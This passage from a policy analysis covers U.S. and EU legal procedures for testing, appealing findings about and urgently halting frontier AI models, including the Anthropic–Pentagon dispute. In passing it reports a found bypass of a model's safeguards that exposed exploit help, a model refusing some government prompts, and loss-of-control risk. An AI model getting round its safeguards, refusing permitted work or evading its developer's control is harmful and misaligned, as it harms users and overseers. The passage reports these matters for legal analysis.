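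The OCC proposed an appeals board with two outside members. They could not be reappointed, so they would have no reason to please the agency. The board would review each dispute from scratch, and the OCC would publish its decisions without naming the bank. The proposal does not appear to be final yet.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, went further by opening an independent appeals office with three reviewing officials on 4 August 2026 (Sanneh, *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel*, 2026). The change came after sharp criticism of the FDIC's supervision, including its officials' behaviour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026).

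Under the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, no current FDIC employee may sit on an appeal panel, and each panel needs one member with supervisory experience and one from industry. The panel does not defer to either side. If FDIC supervisors privately discuss the substance of an appeal with the panel, the bank must receive a written account.

Under the guidelines, the panel also cannot overturn a finding if the result would conflict with FDIC policy, and the FDIC's lawyers can have a decision revised on that ground. The bank has the burden of proof and no right to demand documents. Some commenters objected that this would discourage appeals. In AI evaluations, the burden should start with the testing agency, because it holds the questions and ran the test. Once the agency has produced its data and shown that it followed its own method, the developer would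 have to identify a mistake.

The FDIC's appeals timetable is far too slow for AI, since a model that leads the field for 49 days would be surpassed long before the ruling. A bank has 60 days to ask a division director for a review, and the director has 45 days to answer. The bank then has 30 days to appeal, the panel must meet within 90 days, and it has another 45 days to decide. These deadlines add up to 270 days, or 180 without the bank's own time.

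The FDIC created a similar office for bank appeals in January 2021 and abolished it in May 2022, before it had heard a case. Congress should therefore establish an AI appeals panel by statute, so that a new agency head cannot abolish it. Developers will fear retaliation at least as much as banks do, since they may need the same evaluators again within weeks. Under the OCC's current guidance, its ombudsman asks a bank about retaliation 60 days after the appeal decision and again 60 days after the bank's next examination. An AI ombudsman could do the same after the developer's next evaluation, and check whether it took longer or involved more requests than earlier ones.

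Recent bank reforms also leave banks with fewer findings worth appealing. A rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 requires OCC and FDIC examiners to rely on objective facts and sound reasoning when they issue formal warnings. They can record lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which require no corrective action, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). An AI agency could likewise reserve the full procedure for findings that restrict a model or require the developer to change it.

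### When a court can step in

A company can usually sue a federal agency only over a final action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's process and has legal consequences. The company must also have no other adequate remedy in court. A draft finding would not meet these requirements, and neither would the opening of an enforcement case. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that an oil company could not challenge the opening of an enforcement case against it until the case ended.

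In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), a dispute over a couple's wetland, the Supreme Court unanimously held that an EPA order was final, so Michael and Chantell Sackett could sue immediately. The EPA had refused them a hearing. By the government's account, they risked up to $75,000 for each day they defied the order, but they could not make the EPA go to court. A test order backed by fines of $1 million a day would probably be final for the same reason.

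Four years later, in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court extended this approach to official rulings about coverage. It let a peat company challenge a formal determination that its land contained protected waters, partly because the opposite answer would have shielded the company from federal enforcement for five years. An AI statute could give developers a similar ruling. A developer unsure whether its training run was covered would submit its records, and the agency would answer within ten working days. A "no" would bind the agency until the model changed substantially, and the developer could challenge a "yes" in court.

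Some developers will argue that the agency itself is set up unconstitutionally. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), a maker of police body cameras argued that the FTC could not constitutionally try its case before an administrative law judge whom the President could not easily remove. The Supreme Court held only that Axon could take this argument straight to a federal trial court, without waiting for the FTC to finish. The justices reasoned that an illegitimate proceeding is itself a harm, which a later appeal cannot undo. A developer with a plausible constitutional objection to how Congress set up the appeals panel could therefore sue on the day its case began, although the panel could continue unless a judge stopped it.

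The drafter can make the panel harder to challenge on constitutional grounds. The head of the department should appoint its members, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the SEC's administrative law judges were officers who needed that kind of appointment. A Senate-confirmed official should be able to review the panel's decisions, which the Court required for patent judges in 2021. Strong protection against dismissal is riskier, since the Justice Department announced in February 2025 that it would no longer defend the multiple layers of protection that administrative law judges have. The constitutionally safer design therefore leaves the panel more exposed to political pressure. Requiring the official to publish reasons for overruling the panel would make that pressure easier to see.

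### Fines of $1 million a day

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most civil lawsuits for money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had fined a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they were entitled to a jury, because a fine meant to punish is the kind of remedy that courts of law have traditionally imposed. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

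The Court limited *Jarkesy* on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had fined four mobile phone companies about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) explains that the FCC sends a company a notice, considers its written reply and then issues an order. The company can pay and appeal to judges who largely accept the FCC's findings of fact, or it can do nothing, in which case the Justice Department must sue and prove the case again before a jury.

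The Supreme Court upheld this system 8–1 because an FCC order does not bind the company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the justices relied on several features of the system: the company faces no penalty or interest for not paying, the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings, and a jury need not defer to the FCC's findings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could copy those features elsewhere.

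The FRONTIER Act fits these rulings because only a court can impose its fines of up to $1 million a day. Under a 1987 Supreme Court ruling, the judge could still set the amount after a jury found a violation. S. 2938 is more open to challenge because it does not specify who imposes its fine. If the Department of Energy could collect the money itself, a developer would cite *Jarkesy*. The department might reply that a duty to submit a model for testing, unlike a ban on fraud, has no counterpart in traditional lawsuits, and that the Court allowed agencies to impose workplace safety fines on that reasoning in 1977. That argument could win, but Congress can avoid the dispute by requiring the department to seek the fine in court.

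Even with a right to a jury trial, a developer's fine could keep growing while it waits for the trial. The mobile companies owed fixed sums, but a daily fine adds up. The Justice Department has five years to sue over an FCC fine, and a developer that waited that long at $1 million a day would face more than $1.8 billion. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties severe enough to deter a company from challenging a law can violate due process. A developer could make that argument about S. 2938, which sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

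A statute can keep the deterrent and remove most of this risk. It could pause the count of days during a good-faith objection, end the count if the government doesn't sue within 60 days of the ruling, and cap the total. The Justice Department could decline a case for its own reasons, so the evaluating body might need the power to bring one itself. The fine should punish conduct that a jury can judge without seeing secret questions, such as refusing access, supplying the wrong model or lying about a result. Disagreeing with a test finding should never be an offence.

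### From a draft finding to court

The following sequence would resolve most contested findings within about a month. It counts working days from the draft finding.

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency sends the draft finding, its data and an unclassified summary of any secret evidence |
| 2 | The developer requests a rerun and names the points in dispute |
| 5 | The developer sends its comments, and the rerun ends |
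| 10 | The agency issues a final finding that answers the comments, or drops the matter |
| 13 | Last day to appeal to the three-member panel |
| 23 | The panel rules in writing, after a hearing of up to a day |
| 33 | Last day to ask a federal appeals court for review |

Day 23 falls about 31 calendar days after the draft. If the agency sent its draft on day 10 of a 30-day review, its final finding would arrive around day 24 of the review, but a panel ruling could come as late as day 41. The statute therefore has to specify what happens to the release during an appeal. Delaying the release for the 17 days between the final finding and the panel's ruling could cost the example company about $93 million.

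The FDIC lets the division that made a finding decide whether to suspend it during an appeal, after weighing the possible harms. For AI, the panel should make that decision within two days of the appeal. As with missed review deadlines, the panel could normally let a developer release a model that runs on the developer's own servers, with the disputed feature switched off, but developers should not publish the weights of an open model until the panel rules on the appeal. Emergency powers would cover cases in which even a few days of use would be dangerous.

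The panel should judge whether the finding was right when the agency made it. A developer that has since fixed the weakness should ask for a retest instead. The court should then review the panel's record and ask whether substantial evidence supports the decision. Congress can name the court and tell it to give these cases priority but cannot guarantee a fast ruling, so the panel's decision would take effect unless a judge suspended it.

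Missed deadlines need consequences for both sides. A developer that did not comment by day 5 could not raise its objections later, unless the agency had sent the data late. If the agency did not issue a final finding by day 10, the draft would lapse, and the agency would need new evidence to issue another. If the panel missed its day 23 deadline, the developer could go straight to court.

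## Stopping a release in an emergency

The month-long procedure for disputing a finding is designed for cases where the model can do little harm in the meantime. If evaluators learn on a Friday that a model helps novices make a nerve agent, and the developer plans to publish its weights on Monday, even a short written exchange might take too long. The law sometimes lets the government act first and hear the company afterwards.

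### When the government may act before a hearing

In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court described when officials may seize property before a hearing. The seizure must serve an important public interest, there must be a special need for very prompt action, and a government official must decide under a narrowly drawn law that the seizure is necessary.

The leading example comes from coal mining. Federal surface mining law requires an inspector to halt a mine at once if a violation creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld that power, calling the protection of public health and safety one of the oldest grounds for acting without a prior hearing. The mine operator could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within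 five days. The order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing near the site.

In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that suspended the licence of any driver who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The Court reasoned that a hearing before the suspension would add little because a police officer had seen the refusal and reported it under penalty of perjury, and the driver could get a hearing the same day. An evaluator's claim that a model gives dangerous uplift depends on scoring rules, volunteers and judgment, so the risk of error is higher. An AI developer therefore has a stronger claim than a driver to a quick hearing.

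The hearing must come early enough to matter. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but ruled for the trainer, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided his appeal. In 1988 the Court allowed a 90-day wait for a decision after a federal regulator suspended a bank president, but a grand jury had already indicted him. There would be no such independent finding against a model developer.

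### How the drug regulator halts a trial

The FDA can stop a drug trial through a clinical hold, which it can impose by telephone. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants and too little information to judge that risk. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and it must answer the company's complete response within 30 days of receiving it. A partial hold can stop one dose or one group of patients while the rest of the trial continues.

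A hold has no fixed end. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a British volunteer became ill. British regulators let the British trial resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October. Both regulators were responding to the same illness, so the length of a hold depends heavily on the official who must lift it.

| Power | First chance to be heard | Limit on the order |
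|---|---|---|
| Mine closure | Answer on temporary relief within 5 days | 30 days without a public hearing |
| Driver's licence suspension in *Mackey* | Same day | 90 days |
| Clinical hold | Usually before the hold | None |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Before the order, unless the danger is too imminent | 45 days |

Clinical holds work partly because the FDA already has the trial plan and receives reports of serious side effects. An AI agency would need comparable information before an emergency, which is another reason for early notice and a screening test. Within hours of hearing from the agency, a developer can also make a model impossible to recall by posting its weights, a risk the FDA rarely faces with drugs.

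### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work, two federal courts disagreed on whether the government could penalise an AI developer before hearing from it. The exclusion did not stop a release, since the public could still buy the company's models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal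 autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal legal basis followed on 4 March in two letters under two procurement laws (Breaking Defense, 2026). One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies only to the Pentagon, and the other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers federal agencies generally.

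Anthropic had notice of the contract dispute but no chance to answer the security finding. The letter under § 3252 took effect immediately and gave the company 30 days to appeal. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, which Anthropic received only after it had sued. He wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation.

The Pentagon's concern had some basis. Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the technology's use in a military operation. A commander has good reason to avoid software whose supplier decides which lawful tasks it will perform. Anthropic replied that it could not reach or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government didn't dispute either point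 in the California case.

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the wider ban on 26 March but delayed her order for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other exclusion, although it expected the company to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

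### Why the two courts disagreed

| Issue | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was a hearing needed first? | Yes, because the government showed no urgency | No, a later one was enough |
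| Was the exclusion retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that § 4713 covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that Judge Gregory Katsas applied this wording to training that stops a model from performing certain tasks. He based his ruling on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation. Katsas agreed that § 3252 was narrower.

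On due process, the judges disagreed about what a hearing could have achieved. Lin found that the memo rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". She also saw no sign of urgency. On the day the letters arrived, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and agencies later discussed using its newest model. The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove the software, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

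Katsas accepted that the government needed to act quickly. His court treated any procedural failures as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's petition. That reasoning is strongest if the dispute was about the restrictions themselves, which Anthropic openly defended. But a single technical meeting might have settled a dispute about whether Anthropic could disable a model in the field.

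An emergency order against a dangerous model will usually depend on facts, such as whether a method of bypassing the safeguards works and whether the developer has fixed the flaw. Lin's reasoning therefore fits such an order better. A developer could also cite an August ruling by the Washington appeals court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that ruling required the Pentagon to give notice before calling the lidar maker Hesai a Chinese military company, unless it could show a particular need for urgency.

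On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work until the court decides.

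### The export controls of June 2026

In June the government stopped a public model. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The reason is known mainly from Anthropic, which said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

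The controls barred only foreign nationals from accessing the models. But Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month, and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Commerce's usual authority for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can send a single company a letter requiring it to obtain export licences, with immediate effect and no prior hearing. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, requiring licences to sell its best AI chips to China. A company generally has 45 days to appeal to an Under Secretary of Commerce, and Anthropic's models were back on sale in less than half that time. The restriction stays in force during an appeal unless the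 Under Secretary suspends it.

A company has little recourse in court against these controls. The 2018 law exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that companies can challenge these decisions only for violating the Constitution or for extreme errors, such as plainly exceeding the statute. Anthropic might have argued that answering a foreign customer's prompt exports neither the model nor its technology. Commerce has advised cloud companies that providing remote computing is not by itself an export. But a court would not have ruled on Anthropic's argument in an ordinary lawsuit before the controls ended.

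The government's case was stronger here than in the Pentagon dispute. Customers could already use Fable 5, the reported flaw could help foreign hackers, and a public hearing might have drawn attention to it. Export law also let Commerce act within days, although no statute gave it specific power over dangerous models. Export controls were poorly suited to the danger, though, because they target the customer's nationality, and an American could exploit the flaw just as easily. Commerce formally restricted only some users, but in practice this closed the product to all of them. A law written for AI models could have required the department to state what Anthropic had to fix.

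### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act day by day

Section 8 of the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like a partial clinical hold, an order could be limited, in this case to certain users, uses or safeguards. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary specified otherwise, to later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

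The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer must first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. In that case, the chance to fix the problem must come promptly after the order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
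| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | Latest date for a court to set a schedule, if the developer sues over a final order on day 45 |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

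The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request for a hearing, and the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. If a developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31 and the order ends by day 38. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision may not come until day 40, and the order could then last the full 45 days.

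A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times without a new hearing, but must make a new finding each time. The developer can apply for the order to be lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift it if the developer has met the conditions stated in the order or if the danger has passed. Stating the conditions is a safeguard because the developer knows what it must do, whereas a developer under a clinical hold or an export control may have to guess what would satisfy the agency.

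The bill also prevents the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. This limit would prevent the kind of repeated orders the SEC issued in the 1970s. The SEC may suspend trading in a company's shares for ten days without a hearing, and it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC had no power to do that. Section 8 would still allow a similar result through 90-day renewals, though the developer could challenge each one in court.

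### Weak points in the emergency power

The FRONTIER Act's definition of imminence is too loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm could be years away. The mining law is tighter because it requires that the hazard could cause substantial physical harm before the operator can fix it. The FRONTIER Act could require that the harm be likely before the Secretary could finish a hearing.

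Technical evidence is optional in practice. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for judging the risk, and section 8 doesn't require anyone to publish them. A provisional order doesn't require an assessment. Congress should set a deadline for publishing the methods and require an assessment within a few days of any provisional order.

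At the hearing, the developer would see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, and in 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington compared it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The court accepted that standard for briefly suspending a contractor, but thought the government could wait no longer than about a month before giving the contractor a chance to reply.

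Adequate evidence is a sensible standard for the first few days, but it is too low for a final order that the Secretary can renew indefinitely. Section 8 provides no later hearing with a higher standard, so the Secretary should have to prove that the danger more likely than not exists before issuing a final order. The hearing officer works for the official who issued the order, so the appeals panel proposed for ordinary findings would be a better judge. The bill also entitles the developer to all the information, with no exception for classified material, so the Secretary might have to choose between revealing intelligence and not using it. The unclassified summary and cleared representatives suggested for ordinary findings would solve this problem.

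Section 8 bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45, no court may ever review it. By then the order would have used up most of the example company's 49-day lead and cost it about $247 million. A developer could lose 40 days before the Secretary ruled, compared with the 15 days the trainer in *Barchi* lost before any decision.

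The bill does let courts hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. Anthropic succeeded in San Francisco by arguing instead that officials had used their powers to punish its speech and had denied it a hearing. A developer making those arguments against a provisional order would be challenging the order rather than the statute. Courts might still hear the case, since the Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to bar constitutional claims. The government would answer that section 8 is clear enough. Sponsors could avoid this dispute by allowing any constitutional claim from day 0.

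Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so defying an order for 45 days could cost $450 million. A wilful violation could also bring ten years in prison. The prison term may deter the largest companies more than the fine, because the example company takes in about $55 million a day.

A developer sued for violating a final order could not defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) limits when courts will accept such a rule. A clinic had sued over unsolicited faxes, and lower courts thought they were legally bound to follow the FCC's view that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a trial judge in an enforcement case normally decides independently whether an agency has read a statute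 correctly, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

Section 8 does so expressly, so *McLaughlin* probably would not defeat it. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) also supports the bill. It allowed the government to prosecute meat dealers for breaking wartime price rules and barred them from contesting the rules at trial, because they could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court. A developer under a final order could similarly challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

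That argument fails for provisional orders. The clause on enforcement mentions only final orders, but the ban on reviewing provisional ones would probably have the same effect. If a provisional order lapsed and the government then sought a fine or prosecuted an executive, no court would have had a chance to review the order. A judge could well find that this violates due process. An order also binds anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer, which could include a cloud provider hosting the model, but only the developer may request the hearing. The bill should let everyone bound by an order request a hearing, and let defendants contest any order that no court has reviewed.

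### Making section 8 the only route

Section 8(l) would make this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would authorise such a limit only if they expressly mentioned section 8. Any order outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. The clause gives developers a reason to accept the new power, since they would no longer have to worry that officials might stretch export or wartime laws to cover an AI emergency.

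A President might claim that the Constitution gives him emergency powers anyway. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. A President who bypassed Section 8(l) would be in that position.

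The clause applies only if the official acted at least in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have covered the Pentagon's exclusion, which was based on fears of sabotage and on contract terms. Commerce might also have avoided the clause in June by saying it wanted to keep a cyber tool from foreign users, without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent. An official with a weak case would therefore have a reason to use export law, which gives the company fewer rights.

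Congress could close that gap by extending the clause to any order that stops a model's general release because of what the model can do, whatever reason the official gives. Commerce could still block sales to a named country or military. If a restriction on foreign users forced a developer to withdraw the model from everyone, the developer could request the section 8 procedure. The government would lose some flexibility but keep a faster and more suitable power.

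### Anthropic's draft and the kill-switch bill

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a federal trial judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA and citing Politico. Under the draft, no other agency or official could stop a model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected a framework it had already published.

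The draft uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion, but a narrower list of causes. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Neither the chemical weapon in the running example nor a nuclear weapon would qualify, though the draft could cover both and still have a judge decide. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the subject, since Commerce imposed the June controls on it without first going to a judge, a step the draft would require for a halt over an imminent danger.

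According to Roll Call, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Covered companies would have to build a way to shut their models down or pay up to $2 million a day. Ignoring a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

The duty to build the switch is a useful addition because an order does little good if the company cannot carry it out quickly. But the bill has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, so developers could not tell from the statute when they might face an order. Congress would also need to reconcile the two bills, because if it passed both unchanged, a developer could argue that section 8(l) made a Homeland Security shutdown order unenforceable.

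### Acting quickly and going to a judge

The best argument for letting an official act without first going to a judge is that some harms cannot be reversed. A company that hears of a planned lawsuit could post its model's weights before the judge rules. AI agents attacking outside computers can do serious damage in a weekend. Evaluators can brief a Secretary within hours, while a judge may need time to understand a test and read classified evidence. A judge who is unsure might also wait for more proof, which is a mistake when people could die in the meantime.

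The argument for going to a judge first is that officials may call something an emergency when it is not. One federal court has found that the government punished an AI developer for its public criticism, though another upheld the other exclusion over a dissent. Without a judge, the same administration would decide whether that developer's next model was too dangerous to sell. A judge with life tenure has less to gain from the result, so companies and customers would have more reason to believe a warning that a judge had approved.

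Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. This would address the risk that a company publishes early, provided that a judge with access to classified material was always on call. The government would still have no remedy during the hours before the judge could read the papers.

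Surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The Secretary of Commerce could likewise issue a seven-day order without a judge's approval. To extend it, the Secretary would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real and that no narrower restriction would contain it. The judge could allow up to 30 days while the appeals panel held the full hearing. If the panel found the danger more likely than not, the final orders described in section 8 would follow.

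Under that design, a mistaken order that ended after a week would cost the example company about $38 million, compared with $247 million under a 45-day order. The Secretary could serve the order on Friday evening on the developer planning to publish on Monday, and hear the developer's objections on Saturday. The judge would rule by the following Friday. If the evaluators had misread their results, the developer would release the weights a few days late.

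## How the European Union has written these safeguards

The European Union already has the kind of power that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to order developers of general-purpose AI models to open them to testing, and to fine those that refuse. The AI Act of 2024 grants this power, and the Commission's AI Office exercises it. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

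The AI Act has no waiting period before release, so a developer does not lose sales while officials test its model. But the Commission may start testing only after the developer has published the weights, which is too late for a recall to work.

### From questions to an evaluation

A case would normally begin with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that developers must already keep, plus any other information "necessary" to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

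*Article 92* covers evaluations. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds:

- the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance;
- it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

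The first ground resembles staged testing under American chemical law, because officials must try to get the answer from documents before they test. The second ground does not require this. The Commission must give reasons for demanding access, but it does not have to explain why the developer's own results do not settle the question.

The Act protects the source code of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, more clearly than it protects the code of frontier developers. Under Article 74, national authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they need it to assess the system and other tests have proved insufficient.

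### What access the Commission can demand

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include, among other things, the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and the ability to alter the model's state while it runs. Officials can ask for everything the developer's employees can use.

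An access decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline, and it can set minimum connection speeds. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. These terms address the slow logins and query caps that a reluctant company might use, without moving the weights to a government computer. However, the regulation does not direct officials to prefer testing on the developer's servers.

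The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the test questions secret from the company, but it also removes the record the company would use to check a finding or trace a theft. The regulation does not require the evaluators to keep their own log. An American version could require the evaluator to start a sealed log before the developer disables its own.

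The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. It also does not require the Commission to publish the result, so customers might never learn what the evaluators found.

### Who tests, and who keeps the secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts, and the developer neither selects nor hires them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. The expert must declare interests and maintain security protocols. A developer can object in writing, but the Commission can end the appointment on the basis of that objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

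Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends those duties to outside experts. It also binds them to Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which forbids officials to disclose companies' secrets even after they leave office. These rules cover contractors and former staff, whom the American Trade Secrets Act largely leaves out. Protection is weaker when the public requests documents, because EU law on access to documents allows an "overriding public interest" to outweigh commercial interests.

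*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a tiered system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public receives a summary of the training content. The system depends on companies making honest claims of secrecy. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could obstruct oversight by claiming that basic features of an AI system were proprietary.

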